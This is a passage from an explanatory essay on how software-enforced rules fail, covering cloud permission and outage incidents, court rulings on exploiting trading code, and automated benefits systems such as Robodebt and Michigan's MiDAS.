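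The link's author had given it far too much access. According to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*, it opened the whole storage account, which contained 38 terabytes of data. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) reports that it also gave full control instead of read-only access, so a stranger could have deleted or overwritten files. The account held backups of two former employees' computers and some of their internal messages. Microsoft (2023) said the account held no customer data. The security firm Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft had blocked outside access by 24 June.

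The researcher wanted to share only a few models, but the token, like the mail credential in Zhou and Zhang's example, did not include that limit. The storage service checked each request against the token, so it allowed requests for an employee's backup as well as requests for models.

Anyone who examined the token could have seen how broad it was. Microsoft's own scanner, which searches the company's public code for such links, had found this one, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft said the SAS feature itself had no vulnerability. Wiz replied, in effect, that the feature was hard to supervise because Microsoft offered no central way to manage the tokens, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft leaks 38TB of private data via unsecured Azure storage* (2023). Both can be right, because the feature allowed narrow grants but gave administrators no central list from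 which to review them all.

Microsoft advises users to limit each token to the files and operations a person needs, and to set it to expire within an hour. The time limit does not suit a public download link, which people may want to use for years. Keeping the public models in a separate account would have been safer. Even a link that granted too much access would then have exposed nothing private, although strangers could still have tampered with the models.

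A reviewer of individual requests would have had an easier job here than at Capital One, because a request for an employee's backup is plainly out of place on a link for downloading AI models. But the reviewer would need to know what the link was for, and anyone who had recorded that precisely could have written it into the token in the first place.

### A policy that closed the wrong accounts

To keep storage from being too open, Microsoft runs a recurring job that disables anonymous access to storage accounts the company manages, except where a service needs that access. On 2 February 2026, the job disabled anonymous access to accounts that needed it.

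Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) attributes this to a data synchronisation problem in the code that selected the accounts. The accounts contained extensions, small programs that virtual machines (rented computers simulated in software) download during setup. Customers in several regions had trouble starting new machines without the extensions. Jobs on GitHub, which relies on the same machines, queued until they timed out.

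| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:03 | The job starts and customers begin to have problems |
| 18:29 | Monitoring detects failures in some regions |
| 21:18 | Engineers disable the job |
| 00:30 | All the extension accounts are open again |
| 06:05 | The last affected service recovers |

The policy was sensible and included the necessary exception, but the software used incorrect data about which accounts the exception covered. Microsoft had introduced the job region by region to catch errors early. This precaution failed because of a defect in the health assessment, and the wrong selection quickly spread across regions.

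Nearly half of the 12-hour disruption came after engineers reopened the accounts. The waiting operations all resumed together and overloaded the East US service that gives programs their identities. Automatic retries then shifted the excess traffic to West US and overloaded the service there too. An override therefore needs a plan for the backlog. Microsoft has since promised to practise reversing the job, automate parts of the reversal and limit surges.

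Before the job ran, a reviewer could have compared the accounts it was about to close with records of recent anonymous downloads. The extension accounts would have stood out because so many machines used them. A person can realistically approve changes to security settings in batches, because they are much rarer than file requests. But a reviewer who saw only a list of account names and the words "disable anonymous access" would probably have approved the change, much as Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer. Reviewing each download would have come too late, because the accounts were already closed by then.

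In a survey of 515 IT and security professionals, 65% of organisations had lost a critical application to a misconfigured security policy within a year (Moyo, 2026, *Cloud complexity turns security policy into outage risk*).

### Google's failed checker

On 12 June 2025, Service Control, the software that checks requests to Google Cloud, crashed around the world. It confirms that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, the limit on how much of a service the customer may use. Google's incident report, which the Google customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the crash to two changes made two weeks apart.

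On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check. It released the code one region at a time, but the new part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. No such policy existed yet, so the gradual release did not test that part. On 12 June a policy of that kind was added with some fields left blank by mistake. Google copies quota policies to every region within seconds, because customers' limits apply worldwide. In each region Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

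A blank field can mean that no limit applies, that the limit is zero, or that somebody forgot to fill it in. The programmer has to choose a meaning or have the software reject the record, and Google's code did neither. Cloudflare, which runs network services, had a different problem in February 2026, when a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every network address range of a certain type. It withdrew about 1,100 of them, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.

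Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had prepared an off switch for the new check in advance, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere, whereas Microsoft's engineers took more than three hours to stop their job in 2026. Google's largest regions still recovered slowly, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they read from. The software did not make each copy wait a random and increasing time before trying again, which is a standard precaution. Full recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

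A code reviewer could have noticed that the new check couldn't handle an invalid record, and a test with one blank field would have revealed the crash. Google says it would also have caught the problem in staging, its trial environment, if it had used a flag to switch the feature on gradually. It now plans to distribute policy data gradually too, so that a bad record causes trouble in one place first.

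Checking individual requests more closely would not have helped, because Service Control already checked each one and the requests themselves were harmless. Having a model judge every request would create the same dependence, and someone would still have to decide in advance what happens to requests if the model stops working.

### Refusing or admitting requests when a check fails

A checker that "fails closed" refuses the requests it cannot check, and one that "fails open" admits them. The right choice depends on the setting, since a fire exit should unlock during a power cut but a bank vault should stay locked. Google promised to separate the functions of Service Control and make them fail open. According to Google's first statement, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), its engineers had ended the outage much as a fail-open design would, by bypassing the faulty quota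 check.

Failing open makes sense for quotas, because a few customers who exceed their limits for an hour do little harm. But Service Control also checks authorisation, and if that check failed open, strangers could read private data. Separating the two checks allows the quota check to fail open without the authorisation check doing the same.

To use invented figures, suppose a checker breaks down while a million requests arrive, and each legitimate request it refuses costs one cent. Whether it is better to allow or refuse the requests depends on how many are illegitimate and how much harm each of those would do.

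| Illegitimate requests | Harm from each | Cost of refusing everything | Cost of admitting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | $9,999 | $100 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $9,999 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $9,900 | $10,000 |

The last row matters because attackers respond to the rule, like the builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. Attackers who know that a checker fails open have a reason to crash it and send their requests while it is down. The share of illegitimate requests in normal times may therefore be a poor guide to the share during a failure.

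A third option is to keep applying the last valid policy. Google's regions had been working normally until the blank record arrived, so rejecting it and keeping the old policies would have avoided the outage, just as keeping the old price cap would have saved Aave's borrowers. But changes then stop taking effect, so if a company dismisses an employee while its checker is stuck on old rules, the employee keeps their access.

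People can review unchecked requests only when there are few of them, and approval systems can also fail. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets a company's staff activate powerful roles for a limited time, in some cases after someone else approves. On 22 December 2025 the service was overloaded for more than ten hours, and some activations and approvals failed, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Roles that were already active still expired on schedule, but some customers could not end a role early, and an engineer who needed a new role for an urgent repair might have had to wait. A company can keep an emergency account that works without approval, but it then has another broad permission to protect from theft.

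## Court decisions on whether the code is the whole agreement

Google could bypass its faulty quota check without asking its customers, but an exchange that reverses its customers' trades may have to defend the reversal in court. Prosecutors may also pursue a trader who profits from software in a way its makers didn't intend. In three such cases, the winning side argued that it had only done what the system allowed. Singapore's highest court upheld 13 trades made at about 250 times the market price. In New York, one judge threw out the convictions of a man who had taken $110 million from a trading platform, and another acquitted two brothers who had taken $25 million from trading bots.

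### Quoine's cancelled trades

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a company that traded on it. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the standing offers on its exchange to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped making offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The list of offers emptied over the next six days.

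Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts using the few offers left, classified the customers as at risk of default, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2's program, which normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running if there were too few offers. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

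Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement under which a filled order was "irreversible".

Quoine replied that a risk statement on its website let it cancel any transaction at an "aberrant value". The majority of the court held that this statement was never part of the agreement, because Quoine had put it online without telling users that it changed their terms. They added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because they read it as covering prices that the system had garbled, and 10 bitcoin was exactly the price that B2C2 had programmed. On Quoine's reading, the exchange could have cancelled any trade it considered unreasonable.

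Quoine also asked the court to imply a right to reverse trades at abnormal prices. Courts imply terms only to fill gaps, and the majority found no gap because the agreement already ruled out reversing trades. Quoine was therefore technically able to override its software but had no contractual right to do so. It could have reserved that right by defining an abnormal price in the agreement and telling its users.

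### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. A mistake by one side does not normally cancel a contract, because the other side could then never rely on it. Singapore law makes two exceptions. A contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party did not know but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably.

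These tests depend on a person's state of mind, but two programs had made the contracts before anyone at either company knew of them. Quoine suggested imagining that the traders had met in person on an exchange floor that day. The trial judge thought this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always gave the same output, so the judge looked instead at what Boonen knew when he wrote it.

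Boonen knew that the program would offer ether at 10 bitcoin if the list emptied. But the judge accepted that he had never seen a real possibility of anyone paying that price, and that he chose it mainly to keep the program running. He had lowered the price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister.

The appeal judges still focused on the programmer's knowledge, but they extended the relevant period to run from the time of programming until the contract was made. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that they asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. Suppose Boonen had learned on 18 April that Quoine's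 offers were running out and had left his program on in the hope of a windfall. This would have counted against him under the appeal court's test but not under the trial judge's.

The majority also held that the customers' mistake was of the wrong kind, because it concerned the circumstances and not a term of the contract. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and they did buy at that price. They had wrongly assumed that it would be close to the market price.

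The trades therefore stood as contracts, and Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them. But the majority rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. The trial judge had already declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because a large rise in its price would have made this a substantial hardship for Quoine, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have allowed the cancellation. In his view, a reasonable trader who learned of the trades and the circumstances behind them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He did not think B2C2 should keep a windfall merely because no human was watching when it arose.

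His approach lets a judge correct an absurd result, but it also creates uncertainty. Someone who trades at an unusual price during a genuine crash might have to wait for a court to decide whether the trade was reasonable. That is easy to decide when the price is 250 times the market price, but it might be harder when the price is only double.

The majority's test may not suit AI agents. The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to new conditions, so Boonen's knowledge was a fair guide to what the program would do. A company that instructs an agent to "sell at a good price" may not know what price the agent will choose. Mance's question would still apply, because it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw when setting up the system.

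### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He held contracts that gained value when the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, rose, and he drove that price up by buying MNGO on several exchanges. Mango's software counted his paper gains as collateral and let him withdraw other people's deposits as loans. The price then collapsed, leaving the loans almost unsecured. MNGO really was trading at the reported price, if only because of Eisenberg's purchases, whereas the price reported at Moonwell was wrong.

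Eisenberg said publicly his actions were legal, and he returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's DAO, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. US prosecutors charged him anyway with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

At his trial in April 2024, his lawyers called the scheme a "successful, legal trading strategy" and argued that he had broken no law because Mango allowed the trades. Prosecutors replied that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal", according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. The jury convicted him on all three charges. Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors rejected the argument that Mango allowed the trades or thought it irrelevant.

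Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025, for two separate reasons. A judge can acquit after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence, and courts rarely do so, as Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) points out.

The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little to connect the manipulation to New York. The ruling did not decide whether the trades were lawful. The US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that prosecutors can generally retry a defendant elsewhere after a venue error.

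The court overturned the wire fraud conviction because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement. They argued that by using Mango's "borrow" function, he had falsely implied that he would repay and that his collateral was sound. But Mango was open to anyone, ran automatically, and had no terms that required repayment or banned manipulation, so using the function did not amount to a promise.

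On this second ground, the judge came close to accepting Eisenberg's defence, but only for his conduct on Mango. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not apply this reasoning to Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges. The judge assessed those by their effect on the wider market, where Mango's code had no bearing on what was lawful. A platform's code can help show what its users expected of each other without releasing them from duties they owe to everyone else.

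The ruling still stood in November 2026, when another New York judge drew on it to decide a similar case.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used validators they ran on Ethereum against bots that make "sandwich" trades. Such a bot watches for someone about to buy a token, buys it first to push the price up, and sells as soon as the victim has paid the higher price.

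Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to choose a profitable batch of transactions. A go-between called a relay hides the batch's contents until the validator commits to it. The brothers attracted the bots with bait transactions, and a bug in the relay let them see the contents and substitute a different batch. This left the bots with tokens they could not resell and the brothers with about $25 million. MEV-Boost's designers had meant to prevent this kind of switch.

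Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes. In July 2025, Judge Jessica Clarke refused to dismiss the case, at a stage when she had to take the prosecutors' allegations as true. A three-week trial ended in a mistrial after the jurors deliberated for three days and could not agree, Bloomberg's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to start as early as February 2026. The brothers asked Clarke to acquit them instead, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025), a crypto advocacy group, submitted a proposed brief supporting them.

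Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. She found that they had made no material misrepresentation, which roughly means a false statement capable of influencing whoever receives it. The brothers had sent the relay some false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that this data did not affect how the relay behaved. If the relay had checked the data and released the batch because of it, the data might have counted as a material misrepresentation.

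According to Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, Clarke also described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", and accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the "spirit" of MEV-Boost's design. Prosecutors had argued that the brothers deceived others by posing as honest validators. Critics feared that this theory would let the government write a code of conduct for Ethereum that its users had never agreed to.

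The acquittal ends the prosecution more firmly than Subramanian's ruling ended Eisenberg's. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply*, prosecutors cannot appeal a judge's acquittal after a jury deadlocks. They can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict, because a successful appeal would only restore that verdict.

### Whether code decides what is allowed

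Toon headlined the acquittal "Code is Law", the slogan that Ethereum Classic's supporters adopted after the DAO fork. Clarke's ruling is narrower than the slogan. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". She also noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did, so the same conduct on a stock exchange could have had a different outcome.

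| Case | Decided on general grounds | Depended on the particular case |
|---|---|---|
| Quoine | A mistake by one side cancels a contract only if the other side knew or ought to have known; for a deterministic program, this means the programmer | The user agreement made filled orders irreversible, and Quoine had not properly added an exception |
| Eisenberg | Wire fraud requires a false statement | Prosecutors chose the wrong district for two charges; Mango had no terms on repayment or manipulation |
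| Peraire-Bueno | Wire fraud requires a material falsehood | The relay's behaviour did not depend on the false data; MEV-Boost had no terms of use |

None of these courts accepted that whatever code permits is legally allowed. Quoine's software made the trades and then reversed them, so what the software permitted could not have settled the dispute. The court instead relied on the user agreement and the law of mistake. If Boonen had written his program to exploit buyers' mistakes, B2C2 could have lost even though the code would have run identically. The American judges decided only that prosecutors had not proved the crimes they charged. A victim who sues for compensation does not have to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and may not have to prove fraud at all.

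The rulings make it risky to leave a rule's purpose unwritten. Both American judges gave weight to the lack of terms, and a platform could easily have published some. Terms might not have been enough to convict anyone, since a user who breaks a promise has not necessarily lied. But they would have given the courts evidence besides the code of what users had agreed to.

Three cases cannot show how often executable policies produce results their makers did not want. A dispute reaches judgment only if someone can identify the other party, the sum justifies the expense and nobody settles first. Quoine's customers could be identified from their accounts, and Eisenberg defended his trades in public. Nobody has brought the DAO attacker to trial, so no court has ruled on the open letter's claim that the ether was fairly earned. Eisenberg's settlement with Mango's DAO might have kept his case out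 of court if prosecutors had not charged him. Most borrowers who lose collateral to a wrong price have far less at stake than B2C2 did.

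## Inquiries and audits: compliance checks and public rules run by software

People wrongly billed a few thousand dollars by a government can seldom afford a lawsuit like B2C2's. But when software makes the same mistake in thousands of cases, auditors or a public inquiry may investigate, often with access to internal records. Official bodies have examined a benefits system in Colorado, an Australian debt scheme known as Robodebt, and a Michigan system that accused unemployed people of fraud. In each case, the software's test differed from the legal one. Companies that automate their security checks face a similar problem.

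### Encrypted files that anyone can read

Suppose a company must ensure that only its complaints team can read customers' letters. It writes a check that passes any storage folder whose files are encrypted, meaning scrambled so that nobody can read them without a key. This is easy to automate, because encryption is a setting that a program can look up. But cloud storage services usually unscramble a file automatically for anyone who has permission to read it and to use the key. The company has three folders (all invented):

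| Folder | Encrypted? | Who may read the files and use any key | Result of the check | Who can actually read the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | The complaints team | Pass | The complaints team |
| B | Yes | Anyone on the internet | Pass | Anyone on the internet |
| C | No | The complaints team | Fail | The complaints team, and anyone who steals the disk |

Folder B passes even though its encryption protects the letters only from someone who steals the physical disk, while Folder C, which is much safer, fails.

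The company could add a check that no key is open to the public, which would catch folder B, but a key open to all 5,000 employees would still pass. The company could also compare each key's users with a list of the complaints team, but somebody would have to decide who belongs on the list and keep it current. Even a correct list would not help if an attacker gained control of a permitted account, as happened with Capital One's role.

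### Colorado's benefits system

In September 2004 Colorado began using the Colorado Benefits Management System to work out who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007.

| Rule in the software | The law |
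|---|---|
| Refuse Medicaid to breast and cervical cancer patients above certain income and asset limits | Neither federal nor state law set these limits |
| Refuse Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Federal law did not allow refusal on this ground |
| Stop food stamps for people with past drug problems | State law allowed this for a drug conviction only if the court had found misuse of food stamps |
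| Give food stamps to college students who worked less than 20 hours a week | Students had to work at least 20 hours |

The last rule gave people benefits they were not entitled to. Errors in both directions suggest carelessness rather than a plan to cut spending. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also attributes most of the wrong rules in benefits systems to mistakes or inattention. Testing the rules against the law could have caught these errors. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Benefits Transfer System* (2008), an audit of Colorado's food stamps, cites a press report that the state launched the system early, against the advice of experts and county officials who said it needed more testing.

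Citron also reports that a 2006 state audit found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications it sampled and 41% of the Medicaid cases. Wrong rules did not cause all of these errors. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens, and that workers had to copy data between screens by hand. The federal auditors blamed both design flaws and data entry errors for $11.1 million of excess food stamps in the 2005 financial year.

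The system also made false claims against households because programming errors led it to demand repayment for months it should have excluded. By September 2007, two counties had a backlog of almost 17,000 potential claims, worth over $17.4 million. County officials said each claim took hours to check. Even at two hours each, checking them all would have taken one full-time worker about 17 years.

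Finding a wrong rule did not always lead to a quick repair. The *Denver Post* wrote about the cancer patients in May 2005, but Colorado did not correct the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, according to Citron, benefits staff had to enter fictitious data to get around the system's errors. This unofficial override could get an eligible family its payment, but it left false facts in the record for the next program or auditor to rely on.

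Some wrong rules are hidden in the options a form leaves out. In 2005 Florida's online benefits application had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. Staff could not overrule the form, because it was the only way to apply.

Problems in Colorado lasted well beyond the first few years. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2019), which audits federal health programmes, reported system errors in how the state decided who qualified for Medicaid. Colorado replied that it had already dealt with them, but for many of the findings the auditors saw no evidence that it had. In its *Medicaid Correspondence* audit, the Colorado Office of the State Auditor (2023) found at least one problem in 72 of 80 letters from the system. Some gave contradictory messages or unclear instructions. People who get such a letter may not realise that the software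 has made a mistake about them, so they may never appeal.

### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Australia's human services department designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

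Benefit recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depended on those earnings. The tax office had figures for the whole year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the royal commission, explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that the Robodebt scheme converted many people's annual income to a fortnightly average. It then based their debts on the difference between that average and what they had reported while receiving benefits.

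Mia, an invented recipient, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Under the rules, which are also invented, she can earn up to A$150 a fortnight without losing any of her benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. She earns nothing while on benefits and correctly reports this.

Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Divided by 26 fortnights, this gives A$1,000.

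| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 |
| Correct benefit | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates that Mia owes A$5,525, though she owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Whiteford points out that steady earnings were unlikely for the many recipients who didn't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to this error because the Australian tax year runs from July to June, while the academic year follows the calendar year.

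An annual total can be a good reason to ask questions. If someone reported no earnings all year and an employer paid them A$26,000, they may have concealed a job, and an officer could ask the employer for the dates. Mia's pay records would have cleared her in minutes. But Robodebt made recipients disprove the debt, and if they did not supply better figures, the department could use the average. To correct it, recipients had to receive the letter, understand it and still have the records. Some needed payslips that were more than five years old, from employers that might have closed. No officer checked the dates before a debt went out, so one poor assumption produced hundreds of thousands of debts.

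Unlike Colorado's wrong rules, Robodebt's averaging was part of the design, so a tester who compared the code with its specification would have found that it worked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the method "patently unreliable" in the preface to her report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

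The department had plenty of warnings. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. Tribunals also rejected the method in many decisions while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the software kept averaging everyone else's income until officials stopped it.

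The commission found that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's media statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of a 2020 class action settlement.

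### Michigan's fraud findings

In August 2015, a month after Robodebt began, Michigan stopped letting a computer make fraud findings on its own. Its unemployment agency had been using MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan describes as designed to operate without human oversight. The agency later reviewed the findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported the error rate for cases the computer had decided alone, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave figures for cases that also involved staff.

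| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| The computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

Staff involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random and staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence. Even with staff involved, nearly half the findings were wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged the person's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. A staff member who sees only that someone "earned" $500 in a week when they reported nothing has little reason to object. To catch the error, the staff member would have needed to see what the employer paid that week.

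Fraud also requires an intention to deceive. A program that compares two wage figures can detect that they differ, but it cannot determine whether the claimant lied, the claimant misunderstood a question, or the employer made a mistake.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that when the 93% figure came out, US congressman Sander Levin urged the state to re-examine every finding so that people wouldn't have to fight for a review themselves. According to Bridge Michigan, the system had flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, and many had to pay money back. The state paid $20 million to settle a class action in 2022.

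These error rates cover only people whom MiDAS accused, so they don't measure how much fraud it missed. Other audits found that it could also be too lenient. One found that the agency undercalculated fraud penalties 49.4% of the time over a 20-month period, which may have cost it $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors said the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly. Bridge Michigan describes another audit, which found that the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic.

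### Checking computer systems

Companies use two main types of tool to automate compliance checks on their own systems. A policy engine examines a proposed change, such as a new storage folder, and can block it before it takes effect. A configuration scanner examines existing systems and reports settings that break a rule. The scanner can catch a change that bypassed the policy engine, but by then the change may have exposed files for hours.

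Both types of tool read settings, so they work well for requirements about settings. A scanner can confirm that a company logs who opened each file. It is harder to check whether anyone reads the log. A program could require an employee to click "reviewed" each week, but the employee might click without reading the log.

False alarms are another difficulty, because faults are usually rare. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 folders, of which 100 are dangerously open. A scanner finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 safe folders, or 198. More than two-thirds of its 288 warnings are therefore wrong. Staff who investigate a long run of false alarms may start dismissing correct warnings.

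A high rate of false alarms may be acceptable if each one does little harm and is easy to correct. An engineer whose harmless change gets blocked can ask a colleague for an exception and lose perhaps ten minutes. A family whose food stamps stop may not be able to buy food that week, and has no colleague who can make an exception. MiDAS might have been useful as a list of cases for investigators to look into, but the harm came from treating its output as a finding of fraud.

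Companies also use compliance checks to reassure customers, who usually see only the resulting certificate. In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the startup Delve of fabricating evidence for its clients' security certificates and using audit firms that approved reports without proper examination. Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that the company attributed similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. The accusation is weak evidence about Delve because it is anonymous and disputed, and even if true, it would concern fabricated evidence rather than software that checked the wrong thing. The accusation did make Delve's clients check how far they could rely on their certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points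 in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be the ones liable.

### Words that software cannot measure

Some requirements contain deliberately imprecise words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk". A company might turn part of this into a rule that logs users out after 15 idle minutes, and a compliance scanner would pass any computer with that setting. The setting may suit an ordinary office, but it is too long for a shared computer in a library and could be dangerous on a screen that a surgeon is watching during an operation.

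Officials can keep a word that requires judgment in an automated system by having a person apply it. Citron describes how Florida extended cash assistance beyond the usual time limit for people in "hardship". A benefits worker interviewed applicants by phone, decided whether their circumstances amounted to hardship and entered the answer into the software, which handled the remaining steps.

Other systems apply a fixed limit first and leave exceptions for later. If a doctor billed for twelve services and the state's policy generally covered ten, some Medicaid systems paid for ten without considering whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two. The doctor could then ask a person to review the decision. This reduces the agency's work, since most bills need no exception. It suits a medical practice with staff who handle bills every day better than someone like Mia, who has one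 letter and no experience of appeals.

Automation can also affect which policies officials choose. Citron reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Code for a policy chosen this way might follow it perfectly and pass every audit, yet still lack an exception that some people needed, because the policy never included it. Experiments on translating laws into code have found that even a clear legal text leaves programmers with choices.

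### What automation does better

People applying rules by hand make mistakes too. The federal audit of Colorado's food stamps found that the state had left 34 of 1,167 accounts on its benefit-card system active after more than 90 days without use, though the contract required officials to deactivate them. A manager had also logged in with a retired colleague's name and password. A program could check dates every night and close the idle accounts without anyone having to remember, at almost no cost, though it would need an exception for someone on long leave.

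Software also applies the same rule to everyone, so a single correction can fix an error for everyone. In February 2006 Colorado changed the program to remove an error that had caused excess payments. It also tried to reduce data entry errors by training its staff, but the auditors found that this had not worked. However, an uncorrected software error reaches every similar case, while a careless clerk affects only the families whose files that clerk handles, and another clerk may notice.

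Automated monitoring can help with the software's own mistakes. After the 2023 audit of its letters, Colorado set up a dashboard to track them each month. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy & Financing reports that duplicate approval letters have since fallen by 95% and duplicate denials by 96%. Duplicates are easy to count, but confusing letters, one of the auditors' main complaints, would be harder to detect with a dashboard.

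Written code is easier to inspect than a clerk's habits. Citron could count Colorado's wrong rules because the state kept notes on each correction. But the system did not record which facts and rules led to each decision, so a family appealing a refusal could not easily find out what had gone wrong. Citron also found that hearing officers tended to assume the computer was right. Correcting a rule doesn't repay the people it has already harmed unless the agency can identify them and reopen their cases, as Michigan did.

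Some agencies are now moving away from written rules. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) describes US state agencies that are experimenting with AI to administer benefits. One agency claims that its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, an auditor would have no list of rules to compare with the law and would have to test the system on sample cases.

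## Measurements of deployed contracts and permissions

Most statistics on smart contract failures are counts of thefts, because nobody has a sample of the contracts people rely on comparable to the benefits cases that Colorado's auditors could sample and check for errors. These counts show which failures cost the most money, but not how likely a given contract is to fail. Cloud permissions are easier to survey because a security company can inspect thousands of customers' settings whether or not anything has gone wrong, though it has to decide which settings count as faults.

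### What auditors find and what thieves take

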